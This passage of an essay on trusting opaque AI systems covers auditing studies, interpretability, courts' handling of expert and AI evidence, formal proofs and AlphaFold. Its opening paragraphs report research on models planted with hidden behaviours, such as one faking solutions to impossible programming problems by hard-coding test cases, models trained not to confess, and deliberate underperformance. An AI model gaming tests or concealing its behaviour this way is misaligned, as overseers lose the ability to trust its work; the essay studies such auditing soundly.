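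The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The biggest improvement, to 58 per cent, came from a tool that uses no internal evidence. Another AI model wrote a variety of text openings, the target model continued them outside its usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. Tools that read or altered internal states helped with some models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but they slightly lowered the investigator's success rate with models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

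One of the tools was meant to make a model more honest by altering its internal states. It often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In other cases, a tool produced good evidence that the investigator did not use. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour.

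A better investigator might have followed that clue, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another study in which conversation alone was not enough to detect models that deliberately underperformed. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves small, readable traces. For now, someone who wants to know what a model tends to do should usually start by testing it in many situations. Internal evidence is more useful for finding out why the model behaves that way.

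### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used internal evidence to learn from AlphaZero rather than to check it. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so some of its operative reasons may be good supporting reasons that nobody has thought of.

Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal states that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and it seemed to be new to human chess. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the remaining patterns. They then studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions before trying new ones. Between the first and last sets, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58,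 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

These percentages fit sets of 12 or 16 puzzles, which would mean gains of one to five puzzles. All four grandmasters went through the same stages, so the study cannot show how much they would have gained from practice alone. Schut and colleagues call the experiment preliminary in the version they published in 2025. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have played, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where anyone can see who wins.

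In the study, people came to understand a machine's reasons, but this offers less of a way out of the dilemma than it first seems to. A grandmaster who can now see why a move is strong has less need of AlphaZero's word about it. The idle horn, on which relying on a source's word has no point, is therefore roughly right for that move.

But he needed AlphaZero's word to get there. When studying a solution, he had to accept that the move was probably best before he could see why, and he might well have chosen another himself. His deference had a point, since it changed his mind, and a ground, since AlphaZero's results show how strong it is. Even afterwards, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on about half of the new puzzles, and on those its word should still count for a great deal. Premise 2 is true of positions a grandmaster fully understands, but not of those he doesn't, or while he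 is still learning.

Pharmacologists might similarly learn about unknown drug interactions from the warning system. But for the new drug, they would have no evidence comparable to AlphaZero's victories that the pattern was worth learning.

### Explanations that fit too easily

A good test of an interpretability method is to apply it where there is little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of the same models with random numbers in place of everything they had learned. An AI system then labelled the features the autoencoders found. To score each label, an AI system used it to judge whether the words the researchers had marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active.

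In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as the labels for the trained ones. These scores were not just noise, because the labels scored close to chance when the researchers fed a trained model meaningless numbers in place of each word.

The labels for the random networks could be accurate, because many of the features responded to a single word and a label could correctly name that word. Features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular words, but the scores did not capture this difference. They measured how well a label predicted when a feature was active, and even a network that has learned nothing can have a feature that is reliably active on the word "potassium". A doctor who saw that label would probably assume the system knew something about potassium.

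Another problem is that several explanations of one network can all pass the same tests. Suppose a small network has to answer yes if exactly one of two switches is on. It might check whether at least one is on and whether both are on. Or it might check whether only the left is on and whether only the right is on. Both methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so one would expect interventions on those steps to show which method the network uses.

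In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (subsets of a network's connections) reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network perfectly under intervention.

It is less clear how much this matters for large models. The doctor can ignore the difference between two explanations of a warning if both identify potassium as decisive and differ only in which neurons were involved, but not if one attributes the warning to potassium and the other to the ward. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds a more basic problem in full-sized language models. Researchers can disable a neuron by setting it to zero or by giving it a value it had on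 some other input, and these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits does not hold up under reasonable changes in how the analyst obtains it, and that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable. An explanation of a warning could therefore depend on analysts' choices that the doctor never hears about.

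### When another AI system does the interpreting

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so AI systems do much of the work. They wrote the labels in the study of random networks. The tools in AuditBench included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.

This brings the dilemma back. The doctor wanted internal evidence so that she would not have to take the drug-warning system's word about itself. If an activation oracle reports that the warning came from the patient's potassium level, she has a statement from a different AI system about something she is no better able to check. Asking a third system to interpret the oracle would give her another such statement.

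The best reply is that people can score an interpreter without understanding how it works. If the oracle is right about potassium, suppressing the features it identified should make the warning disappear, while suppressing unrelated features of similar strength should not. The researchers can write down such predictions before running the experiments and count how many come true, which gives the oracle a track record. Lindsey and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of their interventions. The regress stops because people can observe the result of an intervention for themselves.

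How much an oracle's score shows depends on what the oracle has to predict. An oracle that only has to predict when features are active could score well even on a random network. Predicting how the answer will change when features are altered is a harder test, but it can still mislead. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to alter features much more strongly than they varied in normal use to get an interesting effect, and a model pushed that far from its usual states may not behave as it normally would. Some of what an oracle writes may also predict nothing. If it adds that the system was "worried" about the patient, even a perfect score on its predictions about potassium would not support that claim.

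### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the system's explanation of a warning is faithful. Researchers then test it by intervention. Faithful explanations pass this test 90 per cent of the time and unfaithful ones 30 per cent. If the explanation passes, the probability that it is faithful is

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

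If it fails, the probability drops to about 0.18. The 90 and 30 per cent figures need to be measured, most obviously in models with planted reasons. If many incompatible explanations can pass, the 30 per cent figure will be higher. If it were also 90 per cent, a pass would leave her probability at 0.60.

The 0.82 is her confidence that the explanation correctly reports how the system reached its warning. It is not her confidence that the drugs are unsafe together. Suppose that a warning really based on low potassium has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and one really based on the ward has a 50 per cent chance. If the explanation is unfaithful, she doesn't know what the warning was based on, and gives it 70 per cent. These are her probabilities that the warning is correct:

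| Reason given in the explanation | Before the test | After the explanation passes |
|---|---|---|
| Low potassium | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The patient's ward | 0.58 | 0.54 |

In both rows, the pass raises her confidence in the explanation from 0.60 to 0.82. But her confidence in the warning rises in one and falls in the other, because she learns which method the system probably used, and one method is better. The 95 and 50 per cent figures come from pharmacology and the record of past warnings, and she could not get them by looking inside the system.

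The calculation also assumes that the doctor would hear the test result whether the explanation passed or failed. The company that sells the system would prefer her to believe that the system relies on potassium. Suppose the company tests its explanation in ten defensible ways and reports only a pass. If the tests are independent, an unfaithful explanation has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of passing at least one, and a faithful explanation is almost certain to. A doctor who knew this would put the probability that the explanation is faithful at 0.61, barely different from her estimate before the report. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work showing that people can inflate some common scores for explanations without changing the explanation or the model's predictions, so the company might not need ten attempts.

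Much of the best evidence about Claude models comes from Anthropic, which sells them. This isn't a reason to dismiss the evidence, some of which is unflattering, but outsiders can't repeat the interventions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent guide to the Jacobian lens, reproduces a small example on an open model. This helps check the method, but not what Anthropic found inside Claude.

The hospital could protect itself by making the company commit to its explanation and then letting the pharmacists choose the patients and the interventions. The company would have only one attempt, and the pharmacists could include the patients for whom they most suspected the ward had made the difference.

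## How courts, mathematicians and scientists handle claims they cannot fully check

The company that sells the drug-warning system can choose which tests to report. Courts regularly deal with sources like this, because each side in a lawsuit usually chooses and pays its own expert witnesses. Jurors rarely know the subject, and they have to reach a verdict even if they don't understand the evidence. Mathematicians and scientists have more training and more time, but they also use results they haven't checked. Each group has developed ways to handle the dilemma, all of which have drawbacks.

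### Educating jurors or asking them to defer

Allen and Miller (1993), in *The Common Law Theory of Experts*, ask whether an expert witness should educate the jurors or whether the jurors should defer to her. A toxicologist, for example, could explain enough toxicology for the jurors to draw the conclusion themselves, or they could adopt hers. Allen and Miller favour education, since a trial should settle the facts through the jurors' own reasoning, and jurors who adopt a conclusion they don't understand let someone else decide part of the verdict.

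Supporters of this ideal accept premise 2 and try to make it true of every juror. Once the jurors understand the reasons, they no longer need the expert's word. Reaching that understanding takes time, often more than a trial allows. A trial may last two weeks, while the experts may have been arguing about the question for twenty years. Jurors may also think they have understood an argument when it has only passed a weak check.

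Brewer (1998), in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, considers cases where two qualified experts contradict each other and the jurors cannot follow the science. The experts' credentials may be equally good, and a confident manner is a poor guide to who is right. Brewer argues that a juror's choice may then be arbitrary, because she has no good reason to believe the expert she picks, even if she happens to pick the right one. He thinks this is unfair to the losing side. He would give the decision to someone with both the legal authority to make it and the scientific training to understand the evidence. He therefore more or less accepts premise 3 for ordinary jurors.

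Jurors are in a worse position than Goldman's novice because of how the parties select witnesses. Suppose that 95 of 100 toxicologists think a chemical is harmless and five think it causes cancer. Each side calls one witness, so the jurors hear one expert for each view, as they would if the field were evenly divided. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, though judges seldom do. If the judge chose one of the hundred at random, that expert would hold the majority view 95 per cent of the time.

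American federal judges also screen expert testimony before jurors hear it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer who had smoked claimed that PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on, had contributed to his illness. His experts cited several studies of workers, as well as studies in which infant mice developed tumours after injections of very large doses of PCBs. In one of the worker studies, researchers had found more lung cancer deaths than expected at an Italian factory but were unwilling to say that PCBs had caused them. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions and the Supreme Court upheld his decision, holding that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", Latin for "he himself said it".

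The ruling resembles premise 3 but is narrower. The experts had drawn an inference from particular studies, and the Court thought the gap between the studies and the conclusion was too wide. A record of how often these experts were right about such questions might have filled the gap, but nobody had one. The ruling fits the weaker version of premise 3, under which a hearer needs some reason to think that what made a source reliable elsewhere will also make it reliable here.

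Excluding testimony also risks excluding the truth. In 2013 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PCBs as carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of evidence about melanoma. The classification doesn't show that PCBs contributed to this man's lung cancer, but his experts' general suspicion of them was sound.

### How much weight a jury may give an expert

English courts face the same question when jurors hear expert testimony. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes two ways a juror can defer to an expert. She defers strongly if she believes a claim as firmly as the expert professes to, and weakly if she treats the expert's opinion as evidence and gives it only as much weight as her evidence of the expert's reliability supports. Ward thinks only weak deference belongs in a courtroom, because people other than the jurors must be able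 to see good grounds for a verdict.

Ward aims this partly at Zagzebski's argument that a hearer should let an authority's word replace her own reasons if the authority is more likely to be right. He objects that a better chance of being right may not be enough. Suppose a juror looking at a print left at a crime scene would pick the right suspect 10 per cent of the time, while an expert would pick him 60 per cent. The juror does much better by following the expert, but she still shouldn't convict anyone on a 60 per cent chance. The same chance could be enough for a doctor who can try another antibiotic if the first one fails.

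In *R v Dallagher*, a witness who claimed expertise in ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had made a mark on a murder victim's window. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. Ward points out that the study of ear prints was then so undeveloped that the jurors had nothing to justify sharing the witness's confidence. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial but did not criticise the judge's instruction. Prosecutors dropped the case after DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's.

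The case also bears on Hardwig's argument that laypeople have to rely on experts to assess other experts. Ward accepts that they often must, but he thinks this dependence is a reason for more suspicion, not for blind trust, because forensic specialists can vouch for one another and appear to agree even though nobody has rigorously tested the assumptions they share. He thinks jurors still have ways to assess expert testimony. They can ask how well it fits with the rest of the evidence, and a fingerprint examiner can tell them that she correctly distinguished matching from non-matching prints in 99 per cent of tests.

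Courts also let jurors defer on only part of a question, a possibility that premise 1 overlooks. A footwear expert may say that her findings lend "strong support" to the view that the defendant's shoe made a mark. The jurors may have to take her word for how strong the support is, but they can still weigh it against the testimony of a witness who saw the defendant somewhere else.

### A proposed American rule for evidence from AI systems

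Suppose the doctor ignored the warning, the patient died, and his family wants to show the warning to a jury. If they call a pharmacologist who relied on the system, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires them to show that her methods, including her use of the system, are reliable. If they call a nurse who only read the screen, it is much less clear that they have to show reliability. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

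The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft. The family would have to establish that:

1. the warning will help the jury;
2. it has a sufficient basis in facts or data;
3. reliable principles and methods produced it;
4. it reflects a reliable application of those methods to this patient.

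They would also have to notify the other side in advance. Normally, they would need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the warning, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. A draft note to the rule gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

The note has elements of both positions that Holm contrasted in medicine. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, courts should usually find that its reliability has not been established, which resembles the Explanation View. But the party offering the evidence can overcome this problem by having an expert describe how the system learned and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. An opaque system's output could therefore still reach a jury if there are reasons to trust it, as the Validation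 View would allow. To that extent, the draft implies that premise 3 is false.

Under the note, courts would also ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, so the pharmacists' audit would help the family much less if one of the drugs were the new one. Courts would also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, which would make it harder for the company to rely on a single favourable result.

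The committee worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. A jury can watch a pharmacologist struggle with a hard question, but the doctor's lawyers could only challenge the warning with studies, other experts or the system's own inconsistent outputs. The usual remedy for hearsay, or second-hand statements, is to cross-examine the original speaker. Furman reports that the committee doubts the rule restricting hearsay applies to AI outputs because this remedy is unavailable. Bellin still looks to hearsay law for an answer in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. The lawyers' difficulty resembles the testimony gap, since there is no speaker to answer for the claim.

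It is doubtful whether the rule will ever take effect. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that an earlier draft could have imposed stricter standards on routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that poor parties could not afford the necessary experts. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

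In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The earlier draft had exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales, but it is hard to define which instruments count as simple. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts who spoke to the committee in October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

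### When the law wants operative reasons

Rule 707 concerns AI systems as evidence about facts. Governments and companies also use AI systems to make decisions about people, and the law sometimes requires them to give the reasons that led to the decision. In American administrative law, as Babic and Cohen note, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, even if its lawyers later think of a better argument.

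Babic and Cohen call programs such as LIME, which explain an opaque model after the fact, "insincere-by-design". They add that someone who wants a different outcome next time can't rely on such explanations to plan what to change. Nor can anyone use them to decide whether blame is appropriate, since blame usually depends on why a person acted as she did.

Babic and Cohen suggest that where the law needs real explanations, people should consider models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, though they admit that these are sometimes less accurate. A hospital that replaced its warning system with ten readable rules would know exactly why each warning appeared but might miss some dangerous combinations. They think it is better to face that choice openly than to pretend that an added explanation avoids it.

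Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that even an honest and reasonable judge may publish reasons that differ from the ones that led to her decision. Suppose a judge thinks it 55 per cent likely that she ought to allow a deportation, but also thinks that wrongly allowing one would be far worse than wrongly stopping one. She might sensibly stop it. Her written opinion would probably argue that the deportation is unlawful and not mention the 55 per cent. Cox concludes that wanting explanations that match how a decision was reached is not enough reason to object to automated judges, since good human judges often don't provide such explanations.

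Her argument weakens a common reason for preferring human judges, but it doesn't make after-the-fact explanations of software more informative. It also doesn't show how often judges' opinions mislead in this way. The judge in the example at least believes that the legal arguments she gives have some force, whereas a program that explains an opaque model may cite a factor that had no effect on the model's output.

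### "Simon says"

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, too many to verify by hand. Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, asked what mathematicians were doing when they accepted the proof.

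Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Then he begins to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these results, but his prestige is so great that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form. People have good evidence that computers are reliable, perhaps better than the Martians' evidence about Simon, but in both cases the ground for the theorem includes evidence about a source.

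Mathematicians who accept such a theorem deny premise 3. Tymoczko thought the drawback was that their knowledge of the theorem then depends partly on experience, as knowledge in physics does. However, comparing the computer to Simon slightly understates how well the computer's work can be checked. Other people can inspect the program, run it again or write a different one, whereas they can't examine Simon's private calculations.

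In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) gives an account of what is missing when mathematicians rely on Simon. A proof is transferable if any expert in the field can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without knowing anything about who wrote it or how.

His account explains why mathematicians are reluctant to accept some arguments that are extremely unlikely to mislead. One way to test whether a large number is prime is to choose smaller numbers at random and do a calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible choices will reveal this. The chance that a non-prime number would pass the test with 20 independent random choices is therefore at most (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. That is probably much smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long conventional proof.

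But suppose a mathematician publishes her 20 choices and the calculations. A reader can check every calculation and still not know whether the choices were random, because she might have tried a hundred and listed only the 20 that came out well. The reader has to trust that she didn't, just as the doctor has to trust that the company did not run ten tests and report only one.

A transferable proof satisfies premise 2 almost perfectly, because its author's word adds nothing for a reader who has correctly checked every step. But few readers do this, and some proofs are too hard even for referees to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which oranges are often stacked. The referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not certify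 all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check step by step.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a program for checking proofs of this kind. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a part of Lean called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel is small enough for specialists to study, and they can write independent programs to repeat its work. A reader therefore needs to trust the checker but not the author. An AI system that produces nine bad proofs for every good one is still useful if the checker rejects the bad ones.

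However, a formal proof can run to thousands of lines that no one would want to read, and someone who learns that it passed may know that the theorem is true without understanding why. She is in roughly the same position as Eleanor, who believed that eating meat was wrong because her friend told her so, but her source is much more reliable than Eleanor's.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about every network in a certain class but mistakenly defines the class so that no network belongs to it. The claim is then trivially true, because an empty class has no exceptions, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Smaller slips are easy to make too. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula containing a subtraction may not mean what a reader expects.

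Somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof, although in advanced fields the definitions may depend on many others. The risk of a mistaken statement is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. A mistaken statement may be far easier to prove than the intended one, so a system that keeps trying until something passes will tend to produce mistaken statements.

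In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can run the checker and concentrate on the theorem's statement. Otherwise, she can read the argument and consider the model's record.

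The formally verified manuscripts are weaker evidence about the unverified ones than they may seem. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of a model's proofs are sound, and that formalisation succeeds for 70 per cent of the sound proofs and none of the unsound ones. Out of every 100 proofs, 63 are then verified, leaving 27 that are sound and 10 that are unsound. More than a quarter of the unverified proofs are therefore unsound, compared with a tenth of all the proofs.

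Mathematicians could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of the unverified manuscripts by hand. If they checked 30 and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in ten of the unverified manuscripts were wrong. This would take a lot of expert time, but it is possible, whereas nobody can check a random sample of warnings about the new drug.

### Trust in science when nobody understands the instrument

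Many philosophers follow Hardwig in thinking that scientists who work together have to trust one another both to get results right and to be able to answer for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI systems break this arrangement. When a biologist uses a colleague's analysis, she trusts the colleague to know what went into it. If an opaque system did the crucial step, even the people who built it may not understand what it learned from its training data, and nor may anyone else. In that case nobody can properly answer for that step, and the usual account of why other scientists may believe the result no longer applies.

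Peters replied in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024) that scientists can do much of their AI-based work with models that are not opaque. He also argues that people can take full responsibility for a system without fully understanding how it works, and that requiring full understanding could excuse developers from responsibility for their products.

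Peters seems right about responsibility. But belief in a scientist's claim should depend on whether she has done something that would have revealed errors. As with the assurance view of testimony, her willingness to answer for the claim is not enough.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, develops this point by using AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Scientists cannot fully explain how it arrives at a shape, but they have excellent evidence that it is often right. Ortmann argues that proven reliability is enough if trustworthy researchers have done the testing properly. Scientists still have to trust other people about the tests, but not about the system's inner workings.

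In the best-known test, a 2020 competition, the organisers collected proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out, or were about to, but had not published. Teams submitted predictions without seeing the answers, and independent assessors compared them with the experimental results. The developers could not choose the proteins or hide the failures. AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100, where a score of around 90 is roughly comparable in accuracy to an experiment.

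AlphaFold2 also attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted shape. Scientists can compare these scores with experiments too, and so learn when not to rely on a prediction. The drug-warning system would be much more useful if its warnings came with confidence scores tested in the same way.

This practice conflicts with premise 3 more plainly than anything the courts do, but it has limits. DeepMind and its partners have released more than 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories have determined. A competition can test predictions only on proteins whose shapes someone has determined, and proteins whose shapes no laboratory method can determine may also be harder to predict. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some high-confidence ones were wrong in places. They recommend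 treating the predictions as valuable hypotheses that do not replace experiments. A scientist about to spend years designing a drug to fit a protein would do well to have its shape determined experimentally first.

### What people do when there is no check

These practices work best where checking a claim takes much less work than establishing it, or where checking some claims gives information about many others. A computer may verify in minutes a proof that took months to find. Determining one protein's shape can take years, but scientists can use a hundred such results to judge how far to trust predictions for similar proteins. Courts mostly rely on checks that other people have done. A judge can ask for a fingerprint examiner's test results because somebody outside the courtroom put together pairs of prints and knew which ones matched.

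Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right. Dallagher's case was an exception because of the DNA evidence, without which the ear-print witness's confidence might never have been tested. Judges therefore cannot use trial outcomes to decide which experts to admit, the way a hospital can sometimes use patient outcomes.

When mathematicians cannot check a claim, they can call it a conjecture and leave it open, even for a century. Scientists can call it a hypothesis and wait for a better instrument. Courts have to decide anyway, so they use the burden of proof to determine who loses when the evidence is not good enough. This settles the case without establishing whether the claim was true.

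The doctor has to decide about the new drug almost as soon as she sees the warning, and she has no rule like the burden of proof for deciding which way to err. If another antibiotic would work as well, she can prescribe it without deciding whether the warning is right. If the new drug is the patient's best chance, she has to weigh the danger of his infection against a warning whose reliability nobody has been able to measure.
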